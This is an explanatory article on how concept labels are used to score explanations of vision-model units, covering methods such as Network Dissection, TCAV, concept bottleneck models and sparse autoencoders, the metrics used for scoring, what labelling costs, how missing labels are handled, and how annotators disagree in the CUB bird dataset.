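# Concept Labels and Concept Vocabularies in the Evaluation of Vision Model Explanations

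## Why explanations of vision models are tested against concept labels

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and computes something from it, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. It computes many layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, between the pixels and the scores. The network learns how to compute these numbers during training, and no engineer decides in advance that one should stand for wheels and another for stripes. Researchers try to work out afterwards what the activations stand for, and many of their explanations take the form "this part of the network detects wheels."

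A unit is the part of the model being explained. It may be a single neuron, a channel of a convolutional network (one filter applied at every position in the image), a direction in activation space (a weighted sum of neurons), or a latent of a sparse autoencoder (described below). Each unit produces one number per image, or one per position in the image. A concept, like "wheel", is a property a person can recognise in an image, such as an object, part, colour, texture or material.

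Such an explanation can easily be wrong. Suppose someone looks at the ten images that activate a unit most strongly and sees a wheel in all of them. The unit may also respond to manhole covers, or it may fail to respond to most wheels. Researchers check this by running the model on a larger collection of images, called the probing dataset, and comparing the unit's activations with a record of which images contain wheels. The entries in that record are concept labels, and researchers call them ground truth when they treat them as correct for scoring an explanation.

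### The label table

Concept labels fit naturally into a table with a row for each image and a column for each concept. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use a tiny probing dataset of six animal photographs, for which the table looks like this (1 means present, 0 absent):

| Image | dog | cat | pet | animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. cat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
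| 3. dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. bear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. monkey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6. flamingo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Real tables are much bigger. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses 11,788 bird photographs and 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, which makes about 1.3 million cells. Because the original labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels, decided by majority vote. If more than half of the crows had black wings in the data, every crow got the label "black wings", including any whose wings are out of sight. In their second dataset, of knee x-rays, each image was labelled separately.

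These are image-level labels. A pixel mask is more detailed because it marks which pixels of the image belong to the concept. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it replaces the single yes-or-no entry in the table with 50,176 of them. Masks let researchers check whether a "wheel" unit responds at the wheel or somewhere else on the car. They work better for a concept like "wheel", which can be outlined, than for a scene such as "kitchen", which is a property of the whole photograph.

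### Four kinds of method, and the labels they need

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) names the units, or channels, of a trained network. For each unit, it finds the activation level that only the top 0.5% of positions in the probing dataset exceed, enlarges the unit's coarse activation map to the size of the image, and marks the region above that level. It then compares this region with pixel masks for about 1,200 concepts from Broden, a dataset built for the purpose. The unit takes the name of the concept that overlaps best, provided the overlap score (the shared area divided by the total area that the region and mask cover) exceeds 0.04, a lenient threshold. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable.

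With concept activation vectors, the analyst starts from the concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect example images of, say, stripes (30 were enough in some of their experiments) and a set of random images, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations in one layer. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept's direction. Their test, TCAV, then asks how the score $h$ for a class such as "zebra" changes when the activations $f(x)$ of an image $x$ move a tiny step along the concept vector $v$:

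$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which $S$ is positive. Any set of images yields some vector, even a meaningless one, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training with new random images, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts concepts from an image and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues train theirs on triples of image, concept labels and class. The trained model can classify a new image without concept labels, but measuring its concept accuracy requires concept-labelled images that it has not seen. A variant, the post-hoc CBM, requires less labelling because it uses concept activation vectors instead of full concept labels. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) say in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*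 that it needs around a hundred images with the concept and a hundred without.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn their units without labels. An SAE rewrites a model's activations as a long list of latents, nearly all of them zero for any given image, and reconstructs the activations from that list. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active latents, with no term for concepts. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that meeting this objective is at most necessary, never sufficient, for the latents to match what people perceive. According to *Concept-SAE* (2025), people usually name a latent after training by inspecting the images that activate it strongly. Concept labels can test those names or replace the inspection. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and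 colleagues (2026) count a latent as active whenever it is above zero and search for the latent that agrees best with each labelled attribute. Sometimes no single latent matches an attribute because the SAE has split it, as when "striped belly" becomes one latent for stripes and another for bellies.

| Method | Labels to obtain the unit | Labels to name it | Labels to score it |
|---|---|---|---|
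| Network Dissection | none | masks or image-level labels for every concept in the dataset | the same labels |
| Concept activation vectors | a few dozen examples per concept, plus random images | none; the analyst chose the concept | further labelled images |
| Concept bottleneck model | every concept for every training image | none; training fixes the names | labelled images held back from training |
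| Sparse autoencoder | none | none if a person inspects images; otherwise a label table | a label table for the probing dataset |

All four need labels in the last column, and that is where evaluation happens.

### How to score a match

Oikarinen and colleagues showed that nearly all of 19 published evaluation methods, though they look different, amount to comparing two lists of numbers. The activation vector $a_k$ holds the activation of unit $k$ on each image of the probing dataset. The concept vector $c_t$ records whether concept $t$ is present in each image. It is a column of the label table, though its entries can also be fractions, such as the share of human raters who saw the concept. When the labels are masks, both lists have an entry for each pixel rather than each image.

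Most scores first turn both lists into zeros and ones. The unit counts as active on, say, the top 5% of images, and the concept counts as present where its entry is at least 0.5. Write $n_a$ for the number of images on which the unit is active, $n_c$ for the number that contain the concept, and $n_{ac}$ for the number where both hold. Then:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{n_{ac}}{n_a} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{n_{ac}}{n_c}$$

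$$\text{F1} = \frac{2\,n_{ac}}{n_a + n_c} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{n_{ac}}{n_a + n_c - n_{ac}}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union, and it is the overlap score in Network Dissection. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. The two always rank explanations in the same order, because F1 equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$. Pearson correlation can work on the raw activations, with no cut-off. For $n$ images, with $\mu$ for the mean of a list and $\sigma$ for its standard deviation, it is

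$$\text{correlation} = \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\sum_i \left([a_k]_i - \mu(a_k)\right)\left([c_t]_i - \mu(c_t)\right)}{\sigma(a_k)\,\sigma(c_t)}$$

Many readers will expect the definitions of recall and precision used here to be reversed. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the explanation as a prediction of the unit's activity, so the activity is the ground truth and recall is the share of activating images that contain the concept. If the unit is instead treated as a classifier that detects the concept, the labels are the ground truth and the two names swap. Both conventions are in use, and in 2015 Bolei Zhou and colleagues used "precision" for what is called recall here. F1, IoU and correlation are the same under either convention.

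Suppose a unit is active on the two dogs and the cat in the six photographs and inactive on the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. The right explanation is "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues give recall, precision and IoU for four candidate explanations, and F1 and correlation can be calculated from the same lists.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | F1 | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
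| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | undefined |

Recall gives "animal" a perfect score because it is calculated only from the three activating images, all of which show an animal. It leaves out the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which refute "animal" because they are animals that don't activate the unit. Precision has the opposite problem. For "dog", it is calculated only from the two dog images, and it equals 1 because both activate the unit. It leaves out the cat, which activates the unit but isn't a dog. Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two failures into general tests for metrics, and recall and precision each fail one.

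The correlation for "animal" is undefined because every photograph contains an animal, and a correlation cannot be computed with a label that does not vary. Adding six photographs of buildings, on which the unit is inactive, makes the correlation 0.58. The other four scores do not change, because none of them depends on images where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent.

Recall's one practical advantage is that it needs labels only for the images that activate the unit, a set small enough for a few paid raters to label. The scores that do single out "pet" need labels for every image, including those that don't activate the unit.

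### Tracking, use and understanding

Someone evaluating a unit's explanation might want to know whether the unit tracks the concept, whether the model uses the unit for its decision, and whether a person understands the explanation. People often confuse these three questions. Concept labels provide direct evidence only about the first.

Even there, a good match does not prove that a unit detects the concept. If every boat in the probing dataset floats on water, a unit that responds to water will score well as a boat detector. Klotz and colleagues make this point about SAE latents, which can match an attribute without encoding it because they respond to the background or to something that co-occurs with the attribute.

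Finding out whether a model uses a unit requires interfering with the model. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed units from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They looked for the units whose removal most impaired its recognition of ski resorts. When they set four of the 512 units in one layer to zero, the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. The four units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Those names came from concept labels, produced here by a segmentation model, which draws masks automatically. The evidence that the network used the units came from the drop in accuracy, which does not depend on the names.

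The 2017 Network Dissection study showed that how well a layer's units match concepts can change without changing what the network computes. Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of 256 units so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%, even though a network that undoes the rotation in its next step produces exactly the same outputs as before.

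A model can also use a concept to a greater or lesser degree. A high TCAV score shows that a concept is related to a prediction, but Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out that the concepts tested may not fully account for the prediction. Their extreme case is a model whose output depends on whether an odd number of its yes-or-no inputs are "yes", so someone who knows all but one of the inputs can still only guess the output.

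A model may also rely on something that has no label. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built a classifier in which each class score is the exact sum of contributions from its concepts, so each concept's contribution can be read directly. In one example, a "yellow" concept contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus". Some of the classifier's concepts matched none of the part labels they checked. One was ship masts, which had no label, and another was the white blaze on a dog's face, which was finer than any labelled part.

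Conversely, a model can rely on a number that does not measure the concept it is named after. Aysel and colleagues found that the concepts a post-hoc CBM ranks as most important for an image are often not in the image, even though the classifier does use their numbers. Good accuracy on the final task can hide this. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that one model's concept accuracy dropped to 21% because it had learned its concepts from images too unlike those of the task. Without ground-truth labels, this tracking failure would probably have gone unnoticed.

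Testing whether people understand an explanation requires experiments with people. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) describes understanding as how easily people interpret concept-based explanations and how accurately they draw inferences from them. Yeh and colleagues recount a 50-person experiment by Kim and colleagues in which participants had to work out whether a classifier relied on the object in a picture or on a caption printed beneath it. With saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, 52% got it right, which is about chance. With TCAV scores, participants were almost always right.

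Other studies test whether people can understand the concept itself. *ConEx* (2026) had 58 participants match a highlighted concept to one of five candidates and describe it in a word or two, then measured how similar the descriptions were. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) had 72 participants name concepts and pick out the intruder from sets of five images. In one set, the intruder was both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat, so participants could choose correctly for either reason. Even if all 72 had agreed on "bird", that would not show that the unit responds to birds in the thousands of images they did not see.

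## What it costs to label every image for every concept

Scores such as IoU and correlation need a concept label for every image in the probing dataset. When people supply the labels, the bill is the product of four numbers:

$$\text{cost} = \text{images} \times \text{concepts} \times \text{raters} \times \text{price per rating}$$

A rating is one person's yes or no about whether one image contains one concept. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, \$0.06 per task. In each task, a worker looked at 15 images and selected those that contained a given concept, so each rating cost \$0.004. Their probing dataset was the validation set of ImageNet, which has 50,000 photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Labelling all of them for one concept with three raters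 per image costs 50,000 × 1 × 3 × \$0.004 = \$600.

### A bill for ImageNet

A label table needs many concepts. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* uses a list of 4,751 that the language model GPT-3 generated for ImageNet. The training set is also much larger than the validation set, with 1,281,167 images. At the same price per rating, the bill grows like this:

| Images | Concepts | Cells in the table | One rating each | Three ratings each |
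|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (validation) | 1 | 50,000 | \$200 | \$600 |
| 50,000 (validation) | 4,751 | 238 million | \$950,000 | \$2.9 million |
| 1,281,167 (training) | 1 | 1.28 million | \$5,100 | \$15,400 |
| 1,281,167 (training) | 4,751 | 6.09 billion | \$24 million | \$73 million |

Each 15-image task took about 15 seconds, or one second per rating. Collecting every label in the last row once would therefore take 1.7 million hours, or a year's full-time work for about 850 people. It would produce only a yes or no for each image, with no masks.

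The estimate assumes that every concept costs the same to check and that every cell needs its own question. It also leaves out the cost of writing instructions, planting test questions and replacing bad work.

Some concepts take longer to label than others. *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (Krishna, Hata and colleagues, 2016) timed workers who answered at their own pace. The workers needed 1.5 seconds per image for "dog", 1.7 for "a person riding a motorcycle" and 1.9 for "eating breakfast". At 1.7 seconds per rating and the same hourly pay, the cost rises from \$24 million to \$41 million. The GPT-3 list also has entries like "a father duck" and "a cemetery on the property", which would probably take even longer.

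A different task layout can lower the price. Patterson and Hays (2016), in *COCO Attributes*, collected attributes such as "furry" and "shiny" for objects in COCO, a large set of everyday photographs in which workers had already outlined the objects. They showed a worker one outlined object with 20 attributes and asked for a tick beside each one that applied. The worker had to take in the picture only once to answer 20 questions. Applying each study's price to the same 6.09 billion cells gives a wide range:

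| Task | Price per rating | One rating for every cell |
|---|---|---|
| 20 attributes at a time for one object (Patterson and Hays) | \$0.0006 | \$3.7 million |
| one attribute at a time for 50 objects (Patterson and Hays) | \$0.0017 | \$10 million |
| one concept at a time, at the worker's own pace (Krishna and colleagues) | \$0.0028 | \$17 million |
| one concept at a time for 15 images (Oikarinen and colleagues) | \$0.004 | \$24 million |

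Differences in pay explain part of the spread. Krishna and colleagues assumed \$6 an hour, while Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that their raters earned about \$12. Patterson and Hays later moved from the cheapest layout to shorter tasks, to reduce fatigue and get better answers. Even at the lowest price, one unchecked answer per cell would cost almost \$4 million for one dataset and one concept list.

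One answer per cell is often too few. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), five people might have to vote to reach a good consensus on "Burmese cat", but far fewer on "cat". The problem is worse for rare concepts. Krishna and colleagues had three workers vote on each of 10,000 images, 500 of which showed someone eating breakfast. The majority vote found 89% of the 500, and 7% of the images it marked were false alarms. That is about 33 of the 9,500 images without the concept, a false alarm rate of only 0.35%.

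A concept might appear in 50 of 50,000 images, as each class does in ImageNet's validation set. At the same error rates, a majority vote would correctly mark about 45 images and wrongly mark about 176. The labeling would cost \$600, and about four in five of the marked images would not contain the concept.

### Masks, parts and combinations

A mask costs more than a yes-or-no label because someone has to trace the concept's outline. Annotators can trace a concept only in images that contain it, so someone must first identify those images. The cost of tracing is therefore added to the cost of the yes-or-no labels above.

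*Microsoft COCO* (2014) reports that tracing took more than 22 worker hours per 1,000 objects, or about 79 seconds each. At that rate, COCO's 2.5 million objects took 55,000 hours, even though, to save money, only one worker traced each object. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) also counts the steps before tracing, which take 28.8 seconds per object to establish which categories are in the image and 14.4 seconds to mark where each object is. This brings the total to 122.4 seconds per object, about a third of it spent before tracing.

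More careful labeling takes longer. In *Large-scale interactive object segmentation with human annotators* (2019), annotators took an average of 136 seconds to paint a mask of a large object by hand. When two of them painted the same object, their masks had an average IoU of 0.90.

Coarser labels are much cheaper. *How to Efficiently Annotate Images for Best-Performing Deep Learning Based Segmentation Models* (2023) reports price quotes from ten annotation companies, in which a precise mask cost about three times as much as a polygon and twelve times as much as a box. The polygons overlapped the precise masks with an IoU of 0.87. A unit that responded to exactly the right pixels would therefore score about 0.87 against polygon labels, with the missing 0.13 due to the labels' imprecision.

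Labeling even a single concept can take thousands of hours. *Latent Commonality Expectation-Maximisation for Box-supervised Tree Crown Instance Segmentation* (2026) estimates that one set of tree-crown labels took 4,311 hours, assuming 54 seconds per polygon. Drawing a box takes 7 seconds. Software can also shorten the work. *SAM 3* (2025) reports that labeling time fell from 90 to 23 seconds when models proposed and checked the masks and people only corrected them.

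As an illustration, if an average ImageNet training image contained 50 of the 4,751 concepts and each needed one mask, tracing the masks at COCO's speed would take 1.4 million hours. At the hourly pay and fees behind the \$0.004 price, this would add \$20 million to the labeling cost.

Labelling parts increases the number of concepts as well as the amount of tracing. *PACO* (Ramanathan, Kalia and colleagues, 2023) treats the leg of a dog and the leg of a chair as separate concepts because they look so different. The dataset covers 75 kinds of object and 200 part names, which make 456 concepts when each part is counted separately for each kind of object. Each of those can also have any of 55 attributes (colours, patterns, materials and degrees of reflectance). That allows 25,080 concepts like "wooden chair leg", though many of them, like "wooden dog leg", will hardly ever occur. Ramanathan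 and colleagues found it too expensive to label the attributes of every object, so for each kind of object in an image they labelled only one medium or large example, chosen at random.

Some combinations of concepts cost nothing extra to label. If a table already has columns for "dog" and "cat", the labels for "dog or cat" follow from them. Without the full table, testing the explanation "dog or cat" means buying both columns, for \$1,200 at the price above.

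"Striped belly" is harder because the labels for "striped" and "belly" don't determine it. A photograph of a plain-bellied cat on a striped blanket has a 1 in both columns. The combination needs its own column, or labels that tie the stripes to a particular part. The 4,751 concepts form 11.3 million pairs, and rating every pair once on every validation image would cost \$2.3 billion.

All these prices are for concepts that ordinary people recognise. Oikarinen and colleagues note that descriptions in a specialised field may need expert raters, who would probably charge more than 0.4 cents an answer.

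### Asking fewer questions

Most of the 6.09 billion answers would be "no", and many of those are predictable. The organisers of the ImageNet challenge, a yearly image recognition competition, relied on this predictability when they had to find every object of 200 kinds in 60,000 images. Asking about each kind in each image would have taken 12 million questions, which they estimated to be 80 times the effort of labelling one object in each of 150,000 images.

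The organisers arranged the questions in a hierarchy instead. Workers first answered whether the image contained an animal. If the answer was no, the organisers entered "no" for dogs, cats and every other animal without asking again. If it was yes, workers answered narrower questions, such as whether there was a mammal. For a similar job with 20,000 images and 200 classes, Krishna and colleagues estimate that asking all 4 million questions once would cost \$11,333 and that the hierarchy would reduce this to \$1,888.

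A single wrong "no" near the top rules out everything below it, so the organisers preferred broad, clear questions to clever ones like "is there an animal that can climb trees?" Writing good questions took them a surprisingly long time. The method also suits some concepts better than others. An image with no animals has no dogs, but it may still have stripes, which also appear on shirts and awnings.

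Patterson and Hays faced this problem with 196 attributes and 29 kinds of object. They labeled some objects completely, learned from those which attributes tend to go together, and then asked only the most promising questions about the rest.

Patterson and Hays are inconsistent about how many objects they labelled completely. They give 6,500 in their outline but 20,112 where they describe the work and its cost. The larger number would mean 3.9 million labels, more than the 3.5 million they count in the whole dataset. Three workers answered each question, and two had to agree for an attribute to count as present. Patterson and Hays put the cost at about \$7,240. They found that an object has 9.35 of the 196 attributes on average, so about 95% of the answers were "no".

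For a new object, the algorithm starts from its kind, which COCO already records. It estimates how likely each attribute $a$ is for an object of kind $y$ by averaging two frequencies from the completely labelled objects:

$$P(a \mid y) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n_{a,y}}{n_y} + \frac{\sum_x n_{a,x}}{\sum_x n_x}\right)$$

$n_y$ is the number of labelled objects of kind $y$, and $n_{a,y}$ is the number of those with attribute $a$. The sums run over related kinds $x$. For a horse, the first fraction is how often horses are dirty, and the second is how often other animals are dirty. The second fraction matters when the labelled set has no dirty horses, since dirty dogs suggest that it is still worth asking whether a horse is dirty.

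Workers then answer the question about the most likely attribute. The algorithm keeps only the labelled objects of the same kind that share this answer, finds the most common remaining attribute among them, and selects it for the next question. If the dog is standing, for example, the next question depends on the attributes of other standing dogs that are already labelled.

After several answers, few or no labelled objects match all of them. Patterson and Hays tried four ways to choose the next question. The best was to take the 100 labelled objects with the most similar answers and ask about the attribute most common among them.

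They tested this in a simulation with 1,000 completely labelled objects that the algorithm had not used. On average, it took 20 questions, about a tenth of the full set, to find 80% of an object's true attributes. Vehicles took 17 questions and animals 30. Some common attributes were still hard to find. "Stretching" did not reach 90% until about 100 questions, apparently because the other answers gave little hint of it.

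Labelling 24,492 objects this way cost \$2,469, compared with \$8,817 for complete labelling. The number of questions fell almost tenfold, but the cost fell only 3.6-fold because workers could no longer tick 20 attributes at once, which made each answer more expensive. Patterson and Hays projected that labelling the remaining 265,000 or so people, animals, vehicles and food items in COCO would cost \$26,712.

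### Absent and unknown

These shortcuts leave many cells unlabeled, so a cell can be marked present, absent or unknown. "Absent" means someone checked and didn't find the concept, or its absence follows from another answer, as "no dog" follows from "no animal". "Unknown" means the concept may or may not be there.

Storing both blank entries and "absent" labels as 0 can make a score badly wrong. Suppose a unit is active on 100 images, and the table marks 30 as containing the concept, marks 10 as not containing it, and leaves 60 blank. The true share of activating images that contain the concept could be anything from 30% to 90%. Counting the blanks as absent gives 30%, the lowest possible value. Leaving them out gives 75%, which is right only if the 40 labelled images are typical of all 100.

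In ImageNet's classification set, for example, each image has one label, because labelling every object in more than a million images would have been too expensive. A photograph of a strawberry and an apple may be labelled only "strawberry". Anyone who takes the missing "apple" label to mean that there is no apple, rather than that the label is unknown, will count an apple detector's correct response as a mistake. To allow for unlabelled objects, the ImageNet challenge organisers let each system give five answers and accepted any set that included the recorded label.

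In COCO Attributes, a blank means that annotators were not asked about the attribute because the algorithm's estimate of its probability was too low. Patterson and Hays treat all blanks as absent after 20 questions when they train and test their classifiers. If 20 questions find 80% of an object's 9.35 attributes, about 1.9 remain among the 176 that nobody asked about, so roughly 99% of the blanks are correctly treated as absent. But a fifth of the attributes that are present are also treated as absent, and these are mostly rare or surprising ones. A unit that detects such an attribute would appear to respond to images without it.

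In *Learning to Predict Visual Attributes in the Wild*, Pham, Kafle and colleagues distinguish between present, absent and unlabeled attributes. Their dataset, usually called VAW, covers 620 attributes and 260,895 objects. One table in it has brown, wooden, curved and clean labeled as present, and white, metallic and square labeled as absent. "Large" and "flat" are among its unlabeled attributes, though either could easily be true of a table. Pham and colleagues argue that missing labels should not be counted as negative for attributes, because most attributes do not exclude one another.

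They took their first labels from existing datasets. They inferred some absences from phrases that pick out particular objects in an image. If a phrase mentioned an attribute, they recorded that attribute as absent for any object the phrase did not pick out. They then bought more labels until every plausible pairing of an attribute with a kind of object had at least 50 labels. They counted a pairing as plausible if the data already had one positive example of it.

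The result is 927,679 labels for 162 million cells, so more than 99% of the table is blank. A blank cell means only that nobody checked that image for that concept.

Leaving out the blanks is also misleading, because it makes attributes look much more common than they are. In VAW, 42% of the labels are positive. In the complete part of COCO Attributes, where workers answered every question, the figure was about 5%. The two datasets have different attribute lists, but a gap this wide suggests that VAW's labelled cells are far from a random sample. Pham and colleagues found that treating blanks as negatives with very little weight helped when training a classifier. That may improve predictions, but a blank still provides no evidence for scoring an explanation.

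Some cells stay unknown even when the aim is a dense table. According to *OvarNet* (2023), the OVAD benchmark labels more than 14,300 objects for 117 attributes and is meant to be a clean, dense test set. One of its images, shown in the online viewer for the University of Freiburg's *Open-vocabulary Attribute Detection*, contains three people and two airplanes. Of the 585 cells for these five objects, 23 are positive, 364 negative and 198 unknown. The unknown cells include whether either airplane is big or small, which depends on what one compares it with, so more money would not necessarily fill them.

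Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019), in *LVIS*, make a similar point about objects. They planned to label more than 1,000 categories in COCO's 164,000 images, which makes at least 164 million image-category pairs. They decided against labelling every pair because it would take too much work and would force a yes or no where annotators truly disagree. They were also concerned about labels that are correct but incomplete. If a toy deer is labelled only "toy", a detector that answers "deer" will be marked wrong.

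Their solution is a federated dataset, a collection of small datasets, one for each category. Each category has a positive set of images in which annotators have looked for every example of it, and a negative set of images in which they have confirmed that there is none. For all other images, it is unknown whether the category is present. If a detector reports a canoe in one of those, the answer doesn't count towards its score. The detector's developers don't know which test images belong to which sets, so the detector has to look for every category in every image.

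Annotators built the positive sets by taking turns marking and naming an object of a kind that nobody had yet marked in the image. An image was finished once three annotators had found nothing to add. Gupta and colleagues did this twice and kept only the categories found both times. Other annotators then searched for further examples of each category and outlined them. In 9% of cases, often in crowded scenes, some examples remained without an outline. The dataset flags these cases so that the evaluation does not penalise a detector for finding the objects without outlines.

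For the negative sets, they drew images at random from outside the positive set, asked up to five people whether the category appeared, and rejected an image if anyone said yes. This caution is reasonable because ruling out an object means searching the whole image, while finding one can take only a glimpse. Krishna and colleagues showed workers ten images a second and asked them to press a key whenever they saw a dog. The workers caught 94% of the dogs, but when asked to press the key for images without a dog, they caught only 31% of those.

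Gupta and colleagues aimed for negative sets of 1% of the images and limited positive sets to the same size, so at most about 2% of the images need labels for any one category. To check that so few labels are enough, they scored the masks of three COCO-trained detectors with both datasets' labels, using average precision, a standard summary of how well a detector finds and outlines objects. The scores were 34.1, 36.0 and 41.2 with COCO's complete labels and 34.4, 36.0 and 41.7 with the federated ones. In a separate simulation, cutting the negative images from 5,000 to 50 per category raised the score by about two points.

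This is good evidence that the design works for comparing detectors. Using it to test a unit requires a correction, because positive images are far more common in the two sets than in the whole dataset. Suppose a category appears in 1,640 of the 164,000 images, its positive set contains all 1,640, and its negative set contains 1,640 others. Suppose also that a unit is active on every image with the category and on 5% of those without it. The category then appears in 95% of the images that activate the unit within the two sets, but in only 17% of those that activate it across the whole dataset. Counting each negative image 99 times corrects the error, since each one represents 99 images without the category. This works because Gupta and colleagues chose the negatives at random, and there is no equally simple correction for VAW's blanks.

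PACO extends the federated design to parts, where a negative label for an object makes labels for its parts unnecessary. An image in the negative set for "dog" has no dog's leg either, so Ramanathan and colleagues count any dog's leg that a detector finds there as an error. But an image that contains a dog may not show its legs, so an annotator still has to check for them.

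## Why people disagree about which concepts an image contains and what to call them

Even a complete label table is not guaranteed to be correct, because another careful person might fill in some cells differently. Two people labeling the same photograph of a bird may disagree about whether the belly is visible, whether its reddish brown counts as "red", and whether to write "bird" or the name of the species. When researchers score a unit against one person's answers, any of these disagreements can look like an error in the unit's output.

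### One worker's answers about a bird

Koh and colleagues used bird photographs from CUB-200-2011, the standard image dataset for testing CBMs. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues took the dataset's attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. They arranged these attributes in 28 groups, most of which concern the colour, pattern or shape of one body part. Each group has several options (belly colour has 15), and each option is a yes-or-no attribute, which makes 312 in total.

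Workers on Mechanical Turk answered the 28 questions for every photograph. Wah and colleagues took the median of five workers' clicks to locate each body part, but Koh and colleagues report that a single worker with no expertise in birds supplied each attribute answer. They also report that some workers called a species' belly red while others called it rufous, a reddish brown. Wah and colleagues warned that part and attribute labels are more prone to error and subjective judgement than species labels.

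Workers also rated their certainty as "not visible", "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". The README for *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* lists this rating and the time taken for each answer, but nothing that identifies the worker, so nobody can check whether an odd answer came from a careless person or a difficult photograph.

### Why a bird with a hidden belly has a belly label

Koh and colleagues replaced these answers with the majority vote for each species, so a bird whose belly is behind a branch still gets its species' belly label. They then dropped every attribute that fewer than 10 species had after the vote, leaving 112 of the 312. They acknowledge that the labels are wrong for some birds, because parts can be hidden and birds of the same species can look different depending on sex and age.

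For example, most photographs of the black tern in CUB show black underparts, but a few show white ones, and the vote labels those black as well (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023, *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*). A CBM that correctly predicts white underparts for such a bird may then get the species wrong, while one that wrongly predicts black gets it right.

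Koh and colleagues label hidden parts differently in training and in tests of corrections. In these tests, they replace some of a model's predicted concepts with the correct labels and see whether its species prediction improves. If the part is hidden, they enter 0. A black tern whose wings are out of sight therefore has black wings in the training labels but not in the correction. Shin and colleagues applied such corrections to photographs for which a model had already predicted every concept correctly, so nothing should have changed, but the share of wrong species predictions rose to more than seven times its starting value.

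In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) measured how often the species label matches what the worker reported for the individual photograph. They matched for about 82% of image-concept pairs. Counting only answers marked "definitely" raises this to just 84%, so unsure workers are not the main cause of the mismatch. Saralajew and colleagues attribute it to hidden parts, the vote that set the species label, and mistakes such as describing a bird's tail when the photograph shows only its head.

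Agreement of 82% is weaker than it sounds, because most attributes are absent from most birds. Shin and colleagues put the share of absent labels at 80%. Suppose 20% of pairs are marked present in the species labels, and 20% in the workers' answers. With 82% agreement, 11% of pairs are marked present in both, 9% only in the species labels, and 9% only in the workers' answers. A unit that matched the workers' answers perfectly would then get an IoU of 11/29, or 0.38, against the species labels.

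Koh and colleagues' models predict the species labels with about 97% accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model that reported only what is visible would reach about 82%, and that anything well above this must come from recognising the species and filling in its usual attributes. This is slightly too strong, since part of the missing 18% is the workers' own error, which a good model need not repeat. Still, a model could identify the species and look up its 112 labels in a table, which would give perfect concept accuracy without any evidence from the beak or the belly. The SUB benchmark, which Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) include in *CBM-Bench*, tests for such memorised labels by replacing attributes in generated images.

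Saralajew and colleagues found more direct evidence of the shortcut with a model in which each concept score depends on one small patch of the image. When they trained it on species labels, it based its scores for body, wing and tail attributes largely on the bird's head. They also trained classifiers to name the species from the workers' answers alone. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the photographs correctly, while widely used CBMs exceed 70%. That gap is harder to interpret, because the workers' answers are noisy and a photograph shows shades of colour that a yes-or-no answer leaves out.

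### Letting people say how sure they are

CUB's certainty marks are difficult to use because each one covers a group of options. A worker who marks beak shape "probably" may be sure that the beak isn't rounded but undecided between "dagger" and "pointed". Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, had to pick a probability to stand for "probably" and decide which options should share the remaining probability. Both choices affected how much a model's species predictions improved after corrections, sometimes by a large amount.

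They therefore collected new labels for some of the photographs. Each of 89 people answered all 28 questions for two birds, which gave 4,984 answers. For each question, participants selected the options they found plausible and dragged a bar to show how likely each one was. About half of the relabelled photographs were ones that CBM-type models consistently got wrong, so the set is probably harder than CUB as a whole.

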